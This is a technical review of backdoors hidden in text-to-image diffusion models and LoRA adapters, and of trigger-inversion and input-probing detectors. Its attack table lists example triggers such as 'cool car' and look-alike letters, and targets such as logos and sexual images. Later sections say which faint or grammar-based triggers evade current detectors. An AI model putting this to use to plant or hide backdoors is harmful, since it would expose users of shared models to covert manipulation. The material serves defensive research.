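# Finding hidden triggers in text-to-image models and their LoRA adapters by trigger inversion and input probing

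## How image generators, adapters and hidden triggers work

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many such models are free to download, and so are small add-on files that teach them a new style, character or object. Either kind of file may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour added by an attacker that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A model with a backdoor draws what an ordinary prompt describes, but when the trigger is present it draws what the attacker chose, such as a brand logo, a fixed picture or something the sharing site forbids.

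Lukas Struppek, Dominik Hintersdorf and Kristian Kersting introduced the first backdoors in the text-reading part of an image generator in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022). Some later detectors search a suspect model for its unknown trigger, which researchers call trigger inversion. Others alter a prompt and check how the pictures, or the signals inside the model, change. Both approaches depend on how a prompt becomes a picture, so this section follows one prompt through that process.

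### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, a family of open models used heavily in this field's research, first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a cool car" into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a made-up string such as "mignneko" becomes several. Invisible characters and letters from other alphabets also become tokens, even when a human reader wouldn't notice them.

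Next, the text encoder turns the tokens into vectors. Each vector depends on the rest of the prompt as well as its own token, so the vector for "car" after "cool" differs a little from the vector for "car" alone.

The drawing itself starts from random noise. A large network, the denoiser, removes the noise step by step, and in Stable Diffusion it works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the mathematics. In training, the software takes a clean compressed image z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

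zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t grows, so the last step is almost pure noise. The denoiser receives zₜ, the step number and the text vectors c, and it learns to make a guess ε̂ that is as close as possible to the real ε. Generation runs the other way. A guess at the noise implies a guess at the clean image:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

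One common sampler then mixes ẑ₀ with a slightly smaller amount of the predicted noise, feeds the result back into the denoiser and repeats. Early diffusion models needed around 1,000 such steps, but newer samplers skip most of them and use only a few dozen. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LoRA Betrays* that the early steps mostly determine the picture's overall structure and the later ones refine its details.

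The text steers all this through cross-attention. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula. The denoiser computes a query Q from the half-finished image, and from the text vectors it computes keys K = Wₖc and values V = Wᵥc. The output of the layer is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a query or key. In words, each region of the image compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. Where a car is taking shape, "car" gets a lot of weight.

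A backdoor with a trigger in the text must act in either the text encoder or the denoiser. The encoder may give the trigger a vector that normally represents something else, or the denoiser may respond unusually to an ordinary vector.

Some current generators work differently. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* (2026) lists the other main approaches as flow matching, a variant of diffusion that needs fewer steps, and autoregressive models. There is less evidence on backdoors in newer generators. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared input detectors on fifteen attack settings, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or DreamShaper 8, a popular community model. The paper also tested its own scanner on two newer generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, but with only four triggers.

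### What an adapter changes

A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) leaves the weights of the base model alone and stores a small correction to some of them. Suppose W is one weight matrix of the base model, with m rows and n columns. The adapter holds two thin matrices: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. The software then uses

W + αBA

wherever it would have used W. The number r is the rank, and Lyu and colleagues give 4 to 16 as the typical range. A full correction to W would need m × n numbers, but B and A together need only r × (m + n). For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 at rank 8, that is 16,000 numbers in place of a million.

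The factor α sets the adapter's strength, and the user chooses it when generating an image, normally between 0 (no effect) and 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Customization under Fire* that each adapter on the sharing site Civitai comes with a recommended value, and that adapter files are usually 2 to 200 MB. Lyu and colleagues count 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11 million in an ordinary adapter for it, about 1.3% as many. An adapter for the larger SDXL model had 140 million.

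An adapter may change the text encoder, the denoiser or both. Lyu and colleagues describe training both as common practice. Adapters that change only the text encoder are so rare that Liu and Zhang trained 60 themselves to have clean examples for comparison.

A detector has to examine the part of the model that the adapter changes. If the adapter alters a key matrix in cross-attention, a token with text vector c gets the key Wₖc + αBAc. The second term is the adapter's entire contribution to that key, and anyone with the adapter file and the base model can calculate it without generating an image. If the adapter alters only the text encoder, the denoiser has no such term, so the defender must compare each token's vector with and without the adapter.

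People also load several adapters at once. The corrections then add up, which leaves room for adapters that misbehave only in pairs.

Most of the files hobbyists share are LoRAs. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a June blog post by Bossan, Paul, Tietz and Rasul, reports that 7,111 of 10,000 sampled image-generation checkpoints were LoRAs. The sample came from an unnamed outside site, so the figure does not describe Hugging Face's own collection. An undated customer story from Runpod, which rents out computing power, quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters on Runpod's machines in one month. That is a vendor's figure, and it includes adapters that were trained but, in many cases, may never have been made public.

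According to Chen and colleagues in the same adapter study, people choose which files to download by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, and the most popular files get hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. The platforms check the pictures and text that accompany an upload but lack tools to scan the weights for hidden functions. When the team uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and its competitor LibLib, neither site detected them.

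### Triggers and what they set off

The trigger is what sets off the backdoor. It can be a word, a character, a phrase, a sentence pattern or, in some attacks, a pattern in the starting noise. The target is what the attacker makes the model produce. It can be a whole fixed picture, a swapped object, a change of style or a small patch in an image that otherwise matches the prompt.

An adapter's activation word is the advertised word that makes it draw what it was openly made to draw. For example, an adapter for a certain cartoon fox might list the fox's name as the word to type. Sharing sites often call this a "trigger word", although it is public, unlike a hidden trigger. Liu and Zhang found that activation words also produce strong responses in an adapter, which made some real triggers harder to pick out.

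The table lists the attacks on which researchers most often test their detectors, with examples from published experiments.

| Attack | Example of a trigger | What the model then draws |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | A letter from another alphabet that looks like "o" | A fixed scene, such as a whale leaping out of the water, whatever the prompt |
| Rickrolling, attribute version | Another look-alike letter | The requested subject in a different style, such as a Rembrandt painting |
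| BadT2I, character version | An invisible zero-width space | The requested image with a small patch added |
| BadT2I, sentence version | "I like this photo." | The requested image with a small patch added |
| VillanDiffusion | "kitty" or "mignneko" at the end of the prompt | A fixed picture of a hacker |
| Personalization attack | A star in front of an ordinary noun | A different object, such as a chow chow dog |
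| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | A zebra in place of the cat |
| MasqLoRA, object version | "cool car" | A cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the adapter |
| MasqLoRA, style version | "high-quality" before the name of an art style | Violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | "sportswear" | The requested image with a brand's logo in it |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | A password-like string | Sexual or bloody images |
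| SemBD | A particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, in any wording | A scene with several things of the attacker's choosing |

Of these attacks, only MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA were designed for adapters. The others began as attacks on whole models, but Liu and Zhang rebuilt Rickrolling as an adapter and also tested VillanDiffusion as one.

A simple filter could strip out a trigger such as a zero-width space, which doesn't belong in a prompt. "Cool car" is harder to filter because people often write it in ordinary prompts. A search that tries one token at a time may also miss a phrase like this, because the trigger is the combination of words. SemBD, by Chen and colleagues, uses a meaning as its trigger instead of a fixed string, so a paraphrase or a switch from active to passive voice still sets it off. They report that the attack succeeded on every triggered prompt in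 their tests. Triggers based on sentence patterns or meanings are much harder to search for than single words.

How easy a trigger is to detect also depends on its target. If the trigger replaces the whole picture, very different prompts produce nearly the same image, and a detector can look for that similarity. A trigger that only adds a patch in one corner leaves far less similarity to detect.

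PoisonLoRA's two backdoors have triggers meant for different people. The first trigger is a common keyword, such as "sportswear", that ordinary users will eventually type, and it produces an advertisement. The second is a secret key for people who know it. PoisonLoRA describes a scenario in which an attacker hides this backdoor in a popular and apparently innocent adapter, then sells the key to customers. Checking the prompts of innocent users would not reveal the second backdoor, because none of them would type the key.

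### Judging a prompt and judging a model

Input-level detection checks whether a given prompt contains a trigger, while model-level detection checks whether a model or adapter has a backdoor when no triggered prompt is available.

An input-level detector needs a prompt and a running copy of the model. White-box versions read the cross-attention or other activity inside the denoiser, so the defender must have the weights. Black-box versions need only the finished pictures, which they compare with one another or with the prompt, so they would suit someone who uses the generator through a web service.

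A model-level detector has no suspicious prompt to start from, so it relies on fuller access. In Liu and Zhang's set-up, the defender has the adapter's weights, the base model, the tokenizer (the program that splits prompts into tokens) and a collection of adapters known to be clean. The defender does not know the trigger, the target or the type of attack, and has no labelled examples of backdoored adapters.

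Running an input-level detector over thousands of prompts can provide evidence about the model itself. If the detector correctly flags a prompt, that is evidence that the model has a hidden trigger. But a run of unflagged prompts is weak evidence that the model is clean, since the trigger may never have appeared in them. Lyu and colleagues consider this kind of exhaustive testing too resource-intensive for auditing shared adapters.

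The difference also affects how to read published comparisons. To compare their model-level scanner with two input-level detectors, Liu and Zhang gave the detectors prompts that already contained each backdoored adapter's true trigger. This favored the detectors, since someone inspecting an unknown file would not know the trigger.

### Counting successes and errors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target. For MasqLoRA, Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a cool car" for each of three targets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them. The average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 99.8%. The rate matters when testing a detector, because a backdoor that barely works is a poor test. Liu and Zhang checked that their backdoored adapters drew both normal and triggered images well before they began testing.

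A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. The items are prompts for an input-level detector and models or adapters for a model-level detector. A false positive rate of 5% therefore means that an input-level detector stops one harmless prompt in twenty, or that a model-level detector rejects one clean adapter in twenty. The two rates can't be compared directly.

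Most detectors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Liu and Zhang set the threshold so that 90% of clean reference adapters scored below it. Their scanner then caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to the 95% level reduced false alarms to 5.24%, but also reduced the share of backdoored adapters caught to 84.29%.

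AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate backdoored items from clean ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. An AUC below 50% means the detector tends to rank clean items as more suspicious. In Liu and Zhang's input-level tests, an attention-based method called DAA-S had an AUC of about 17% against BadT2I's invisible character.

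Detectors that try to identify the trigger itself are scored with Hit@1 and Hit@5. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the top candidate is a trigger token, and Hit@5 is the share in which at least one of the top five is. Finding any one token of a multi-token trigger counts as a hit, so a high score does not always mean that the detector has recovered the full trigger.

The chance that a flagged file really is backdoored, called the precision, depends on how common backdoors are as well as on these rates. Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 clean ones, and with that even split roughly 90% of the flagged adapters were backdoored. If a sharing site held 10,000 adapters and 1% of them (an assumed rate) were backdoored, the same scanner would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 1,084 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged adapters would then be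 backdoored. The stricter threshold would raise the precision to about 14%, but the scanner would miss 16 of the 100 backdoors instead of 3.

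## Reconstructing triggers hidden in the starting noise

Trigger inversion for diffusion models began with triggers hidden in the random noise from which generation starts, not in the prompt. Three attacks from 2023, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, use such triggers. (VillanDiffusion also has the prompt version described earlier, but in this section the name means the noise version.) The trigger might be a grey box or a small stop sign added to the noise, and it makes the model generate the attacker's picture, such as a hat or a cat. Most of the models in these experiments take no prompt and generate small photographs or faces like those in their training data.

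*Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) explains why a denoiser can pick up such a pattern. During training, noise containing the pattern repeatedly appears with the attacker's target, so the pattern gives the denoiser information about the picture it has to recover.

Triggers hidden in the starting noise are much easier to search for than trigger words. A noise trigger is a grid of numbers the size of the image, and a slight change to any number slightly changes the model's output. A defender can therefore use gradient descent, starting from a random pattern and repeatedly adjusting each number by a small amount in the direction that reduces some error.

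Choosing the error is the hard part. Older detectors for image classifiers look for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign a given label, and they flag the classifier if one label needs a far smaller pattern than the others. An image generator has no labels, and the defender doesn't know which picture the attacker chose. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first detector for backdoored diffusion models, which instead searches for a shift that the trigger causes in the denoiser's predictions.

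### The shift a trigger leaves behind

Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel. If someone adds a trigger r, the noise averages r instead, and the model has to get rid of r on the way to the target picture. For BadDiffusion, the half-finished image at step t is

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε + (1 − √aₜ) · r

This is the ordinary noising formula with one more term, and z₀ is the attacker's target. At the noisiest step aₜ is almost 0, so nearly all of r is present. In the finished picture aₜ is 1, so r is absent.

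The standard sampler has no separate instruction for removing r. It subtracts only what the denoiser predicts to be noise, so a backdoored denoiser must include part of the trigger in that prediction. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, work out how much. Let βₜ be the small share of noise that step t adds, so that aₜ = (1 − βₜ) · aₜ₋₁. To go back one step, the sampler computes

zₜ₋₁ = (zₜ − βₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + a little fresh noise

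To stay on the backdoor's path, the bracket must also lose an amount (1 − √(1 − βₜ)) · r. Only the prediction ε̂ can supply it, which gives

ε̂ = ε + λₜ · r, where λₜ = (1 − √(1 − βₜ)) · √(1 − aₜ) / βₜ

The value of λₜ depends only on the noise schedule, not on the trigger. In the schedule Truong and Le used, βₜ is 0.02 at the noisiest step and aₜ is close to 0, so λₜ is about 0.50. Over many draws of noise, ε averages to zero, leaving about half the trigger.

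### Elijah's search

An and colleagues look for a pattern τ that produces this kind of shift. At the first denoising step, T, they minimise

L(τ) = ‖ average of ε̂(ε + τ, T) − λτ ‖

The software adds a candidate pattern τ to a batch of random noise (100 draws for the smallest images), runs the denoiser once and averages its predictions. If the average differs from λτ, the software adjusts τ and tries again, for up to 100 rounds. The method needs the model's weights but no real images.

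They use only the first step because the defender knows its input is plain noise plus τ. Using any later step would require running the earlier ones first. They set λ to 0.5 for standard pixel-based models after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their test models. The formula above shows why 0.5 worked, at least for BadDiffusion.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image has a single pixel. The starting noise is then one number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the trigger be 10 and λ be 0.5.

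The denoiser returns ordinary noise unchanged, since at this step the input is all noise. If the noise contains the trigger, the denoiser returns the noise plus half the trigger. For example, with a trigger of 10 and noise of 0.7, the input is 10.7 and the prediction is 0.7 + 5 = 5.7. The noise averages zero over many draws, so the predictions average 5, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the trigger.

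But the defender doesn't know about the 10 and has to try candidates. Assume the backdoored denoiser treats any input above 5 as triggered, because such inputs are closer to 10 than to 0. A clean denoiser always returns its input. The error is the gap between the average prediction and half the candidate.

| Candidate τ | Average prediction, backdoored model | Half the candidate | Error, backdoored model | Error, clean model |
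|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

For the clean model, the error is zero only at 0, which means no trigger. For the backdoored model, it is also zero at 5 and 10. The 5 is a false solution, because half the inputs land on each side of the boundary and the average happens to be right. Generating some images would distinguish the two candidates, since 10 produces the attacker's target almost every time and 5 produces it only half the time.

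A trigger can shift each number in a real image by much less than 10 because the image contains many numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. With noise of size 1, shifting each of them by 0.18 separates triggered noise from ordinary noise about as well as shifting a single number by 10.

### Judging the images

Unlike in the example, a search on a real clean denoiser can end at a non-zero pattern, so An and colleagues don't treat the recovered pattern as proof of a hidden trigger. They add it to fresh noise, generate 16 images and calculate two scores.

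The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images:

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

Sixteen images make 120 pairs. Despite the name, a low score means the images are alike, as they should be if each one is the attacker's target.

The total-variation score measures how noisy an image is. A common version adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

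An attacker's target is normally a proper picture, which has a low score. A clean model given an odd pattern in its starting noise usually produces a poor picture, because it was never trained on such noise.

An and colleagues used two methods to decide from the scores whether a model was backdoored. The first is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack from the one under test. The second needs only clean models. It sets a threshold on one of the scores so that 5% of the clean models fall below it, then flags any model that scores lower.

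They tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering all three attacks, three types of diffusion model and 13 samplers. The random forest classified every model correctly in five of the seven reported groups and 98% of models in the other two, both of which involved TrojDiff. The uniformity threshold alone was 92% accurate for BadDiffusion on small images and 100% accurate in the other groups. The total-variation threshold was 96% to 100% accurate.

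The recovered patterns usually differed from the real triggers. In one experiment, An and colleagues retrained a backdoored model without clean images until the real trigger stopped working. Their search then found another pattern that still produced the target. Many patterns can activate the same backdoor, and finding any of them is enough for detection, but a recovered pattern is not reliable evidence of what the attacker's trigger looked like.

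A bigger limitation is the assumption that the target is a single image. Some versions of TrojDiff make the model draw any horse, or any handwritten 7, and those pictures can vary a good deal.

### Cancelling an unknown shift

For TrojDiff, λ is 0 rather than 0.5, because the attack switches to a special sampler that removes the trigger, so the denoiser's prediction contains none of it. For VillanDiffusion, λ depends on choices that the defender can't see. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know λ.

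Their method makes two noisy inputs, z₁ and z₂, which are identical except for their random noise, ε₁ and ε₂. It then minimises

L(r) = ‖ [ε̂(z₁) − ε₁] − [ε̂(z₂) − ε₂] ‖ − w‖r‖

With the right trigger, both brackets equal the same unknown multiple of r, so their difference is zero. The final term, which has a small weight w, favors larger patterns. Without it, the search could return r = 0, which also makes the difference zero.

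Building z₁ and z₂ requires the attacker's target picture, which the defender doesn't have, so TERD uses substitutes in two stages. For the first 3,000 rounds, it works only near the noisiest step, where the picture has almost no influence, and replaces the picture with random noise to get a rough trigger. For another 1,000 rounds, it runs a ten-step sampler from the rough trigger and uses the resulting image as the target picture. The detector flagged two-thirds of clean models when TERD used only the first stage, and missed 22% of backdoored models when it used only the second.

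Mo and colleagues then judge the pattern instead of the images. For each pixel, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the noise with the trigger and ordinary noise. If the trigger only shifts the average, the divergence is r²/2 for a pixel whose average shifts by r. They then take the mean and variance of the divergence over all pixels. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the mean, while a small patch mostly raises the variance. For example, a shift of 0.32 at every pixel and a shift of 1 at a tenth of the pixels both give a mean of about 0.05, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.0225 for the second. On clean models, they found that the search ends close to zero and both the mean and variance stay low.

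Once the defender has a trigger, TERD can also check individual inputs. It flags starting noise that is more probable under the distribution centred on the trigger than under the ordinary one. In the one-pixel example, it would flag any starting noise above 5.

Mo and colleagues report that TERD classified every model correctly for all three attacks in tests on small images, which included 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. It also made no mistakes on 50,000 samples of starting noise. Its results were also perfect on larger images of faces, including for a VillanDiffusion backdoor in a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images as Stable Diffusion does.

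Elijah did much worse in the same tests. It caught 52% of BadDiffusion models, and in the TrojDiff test it flagged every model, clean or not. This is partly because Mo and colleagues trained the final classifier on a single BadDiffusion set-up, so it had to generalise further than in Elijah's own tests. They also found that Elijah's recovered triggers sometimes produced badly degraded images, which give an image-based test little usable evidence.

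TERD's detection got worse when Mo and colleagues shrank TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its normal strength. They weren't very concerned, because the model's ordinary images also deteriorated so much that a person would notice.

### Searching for a loss of variety

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, dropped the shift in the predicted noise altogether. They search for a pattern that makes the finished images alike. In each round their software generates a batch of images and passes them through CLIP, a model that gives similar pictures similar vectors. The error to minimise is

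1 − average cosine similarity between the image vectors + w × entropy penalty

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so identical images bring the first part down to 0.

The entropy penalty is meant to keep the search from settling on "natural" triggers, which Jiang and colleagues found in every diffusion model, including clean ones. These patterns make the model produce the same meaningless image again and again, often plain colour or static. Entropy measures how varied an image's pixel values are. It is very low for plain colour and very high for static, so the penalty steers the search towards images with entropy between 0.1 and 8.5. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff. A plain black target image would fall outside these limits, though it would do little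 harm.

Diff-Cleanse classifies a model as backdoored if at least half of the generated images form one cluster, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between them. When the target is a class such as horses, the required similarity drops to 0.75. The method doesn't need a collection of clean or backdoored models to learn from, which helps anyone inspecting a single downloaded model.

Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Detection accuracy was 97% for VillanDiffusion with fast samplers on small images and 100% in all the other groups, including TrojDiff models whose targets were horses or handwritten digits. The recovered triggers worked 71% of the time for horses and 73% for digits, compared with 83% or more when the target was a single picture.

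A working trigger is useful evidence because the defender can look at the pictures it produces. In these tests, Elijah's detection accuracy was 100% for two of the VillanDiffusion groups, but its recovered triggers produced the target image only 12% of the time in one group and never in the other. The defender would have had few or no target images to support those verdicts.

### Following the shift through several steps

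Truong and Le tried to use the shift at more than one denoising step. Elijah checks only one step, but a real trigger leaves a shift at all of them. To use the others, the defender needs λₜ for each one.

Because λₜ doesn't depend on the trigger, PureDiffusion can measure it with a trigger of the defender's own. The defender installs a known pattern in a spare copy of the suspect model, runs the copy and checks how much of the pattern turns up in the predicted noise at each step:

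λₜ = (ε̂ₜ · d) / ‖d‖²

where d is the known pattern. The search then looks for an unknown trigger whose shift matches these values over several steps. Since it has to trace each prediction back through all the earlier steps, it needs a lot of computing power, and Truong and Le used only about the first 10 of 1,000 steps.

PureDiffusion was compared with Elijah on ten combinations of trigger and target, all of them BadDiffusion attacks on small images. On average, the triggers that Elijah recovered produced the target 50% of the time. PureDiffusion's did so 88.75% of the time, the same average as the real triggers. Elijah did worst on a big stop sign, where its pattern never worked and PureDiffusion's worked 69% of the time. PureDiffusion's pattern was also closer to the real trigger in nine of the ten cases. The paper gives no detection accuracy, so these results show better reconstruction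 but not necessarily better detection.

An extended version, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), separates what a backdoored denoiser predicts into a content shift, which any diffusion model has, and a trigger shift, which only a backdoor adds. It searches for the trigger with two objectives instead of one. Its detection stage combines a test on the generated images, like Elijah's, with a test on the recovered trigger, like TERD's. This makes sense because Elijah's image test failed when the recovered trigger was a poor copy, and TERD's trigger test got worse when the trigger was weak.

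### Triggers the searches miss

*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) introduces an attack with noise triggers too faint for a person to see. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion detected none of the models backdoored with it, and none of those backdoored with UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with a nearly invisible trigger. People who publish an attack have a reason to make detectors look weak, but PureDiffusion is Truong and Le's own detector, which makes the result more convincing.

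Truong and Le also report that models with their faint triggers still generate ordinary images well. This undermines the reassurance from TERD's weak-trigger test, where a trigger faint enough to evade detection also spoiled the model's ordinary images. A defender therefore can't count on visible damage as a warning.

The same tests included VillanDiffusion with its usual, visible stop sign. PureDiffusion caught all of those models, TERD caught 86% and Elijah caught 15%. For Elijah, this was the fourth published result against the same attack:

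| Who tested Elijah | Result against VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Random forest correct for every model |
| Mo and colleagues | 62% of backdoored models caught, but 97% of clean models flagged |
| Jiang and colleagues | Accuracy from 50% to 100%, depending on the type of model and the images |
| Truong and Le | 15% of backdoored models caught |

The four teams used different models, triggers and samplers, and at least one trained the final classifier differently, so a detection rate "close to 100%" may not hold under other conditions. TERD caught every VillanDiffusion model in its own tests but 86% in another team's. Truong and Le did not test Diff-Cleanse.

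A defender can also counter a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) groups backdoor defences for diffusion models into three approaches: stopping abnormal noise before it reaches the model, reconstructing the trigger, and checking the outputs for unusual changes. DisDet takes the first approach, measuring how far the starting noise departs from a normal distribution. A trigger that closely resembles ordinary noise is a problem for this approach too. *UFID* (2024) alters an input and compares the resulting images, and unlike TERD it needs no access to the weights.

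### Why this does not carry over to prompts and adapters

All four inversion methods depend on changing the trigger in small steps. Gradient descent can change a pixel in the starting noise by 0.01 to reduce the error, but there is no word one hundredth of the way from "cool" to "beautiful". A search for a trigger in the prompt has to choose among whole tokens, and a small change in the right direction may not correspond to any of them.

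Mo and colleagues left out prompt triggers, arguing that cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the inputs would easily stop such attacks. That looks too optimistic for adapters, because cleaning the text encoder does not remove a backdoor in the denoiser, and a person would let a trigger like "cool car" through.

An adapter's trigger is also unlikely to be in the starting noise. An adapter file contains no noise, and whoever loads it normally generates images with their own software, which draws new random noise each time. An attacker who has only uploaded a file therefore has no opportunity to add a pattern to the noise. TrojDiff would be even harder to use this way because it also needs its own sampler.

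There are exceptions. A company that runs a generator for other people controls the noise and could add a trigger to it. In inpainting, where a model fills in the missing part of a picture, the trigger can be in the picture the user supplies, and An and colleagues detected a BadDiffusion backdoor of this kind. *TEMPO-Diffusion* also describes triggers that consist of a pattern in certain uncommon noise seeds. A seed is the number from which software generates random noise. Reusing one of these seeds could set off the backdoor without anyone altering the noise, but a random draw would be unlikely to do so.

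A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that an ordinary downloaded adapter has no trigger. An adapter that turns "cool car" into a cat works from ordinary starting noise, which averages zero whether or not the phrase is in the prompt. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion would have no shift in the noise to recover, and Diff-Cleanse would vary the noise even though the trigger is in the prompt.

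## Searching for a trigger among words

A defender looking for a trigger in a prompt usually doesn't know what it would make the model draw. In their 2024 survey, Truong and colleagues listed finding such triggers as an open problem, since existing work had reconstructed only triggers in the noise. Researchers have since published several ways to search for what an adapter has learned. Most look for a concealed subject, such as a celebrity the uploader didn't mention, rather than a backdoor.

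### Two unknowns

Let G be the suspect model, p an ordinary prompt, t a possible trigger and y a possible target. Write p ⊕ t for the prompt with the trigger inserted, and match(x, y) for a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well image x shows y. A defender who knew the target could look for the t that maximises

average over p of match(G(p ⊕ t), y)

A defender who knew the trigger would have even less to do, since they could just type it and look at the pictures. But a defender who knows neither the trigger t nor the target y has to maximise over both together. Any clean model then fails the test, because setting t to "zebra" and y to a zebra gives a score close to 1.

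The obvious repair is to subtract what the base model G₀ does with the same prompt:

D(t, y) = average over p of [match(G(p ⊕ t), y) − match(G₀(p ⊕ t), y)]

For the adapter that turns "cool car" into a plane, the candidate "plane" now scores about 0, because both models draw planes, while "cool car" scores close to 1. But the adapter's activation word may also score close to 1, because it makes the adapter draw a subject that the base model can't. D therefore detects whatever the adapter has learned, including what its uploader advertises.

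If an adapter advertises an activation word, the defender could exclude it from the search. But Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, collected the metadata of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no activation word. A strange-looking word is also weak evidence of a hidden trigger. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on finding adapters made for child sexual abuse material, examined the metadata of 63,288 image adapters. About a fifth came with detailed training records, and 12.4% of those used a rare string such as "sks" or "f10wer3".

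Not knowing the target also makes it hard to choose the match score. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts targets into four types: a whole replacement scene, a swapped object, a changed style and a changed action. A score that compares the main objects would detect a bird generated in place of a dog, but could miss a change of style. A broader score would detect both, but it would also pick up the adapter's harmless side effects.

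Guessing the target first doesn't get around this, because there is no list of targets to try. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, an inversion strategy used elsewhere is infeasible for diffusion models because the range of possible images is vast.

### Counting the candidates

The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Order matters and a token may repeat, so there are 49,408ⁿ possible triggers of n tokens.

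| Length of trigger | Example | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "coffee" | 49,408 |
| Two tokens | "cool car" | 2.4 billion |
| Three tokens | A made-up word that splits into three pieces | 121 trillion |
| Five tokens | "I like this photo." | About 3 × 10²³ |

Even these figures hold only if the defender knows where in the prompt to put the candidate. Truong and colleagues point out that an attacker may put a trigger before or after the prompt, or replace part of the prompt with it. A defender who already has a suspicious prompt has far less to search. T2IShield, for example, only has to find the trigger among that prompt's words.

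Newer generators have more possible triggers to search. According to Chen, Jeong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and HiDream-I1 has four, some of them based on large language models with their own vocabularies. Llama 3.1, for instance, has about 128,000 tokens, which make about 16 billion ordered pairs. In the researchers' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, the smallest set of encoders an attacker had to alter depended on the type of target, so a defender can't safely check only one encoder.

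Look-alike characters, on the other hand, barely affect the count. A single foreign letter becomes one token or a few, so it falls in the upper rows of the table. But a search limited to unaccented English letters would try none of the six characters that *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists as Rickrolling triggers in its experiments: two Cyrillic letters, a Greek one, an Armenian one and two accented Latin ones.

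### Triggers with no fixed words

Some triggers are sentence patterns rather than strings. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns such as determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The girl with a kite runs through grass" and "A man in the boat waits for rain" both fit this pattern, though they share only the words "a" and "the". The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

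Suppose each noun slot accepts 1,000 words, the verb slot 300, each preposition slot 20 and each determiner slot 5. The pattern then covers 3 × 10¹⁵ sentences, all meant to work as triggers. A search that inserts tokens into "a photo of ..." will still never produce one, because that prompt can't have the right grammar. Zhang and colleagues also made the backdoor sensitive to small edits, so adding, deleting or swapping words turns it off. A prompt that is close to a trigger therefore gives no useful signal to a search that improves prompts one word at a time.

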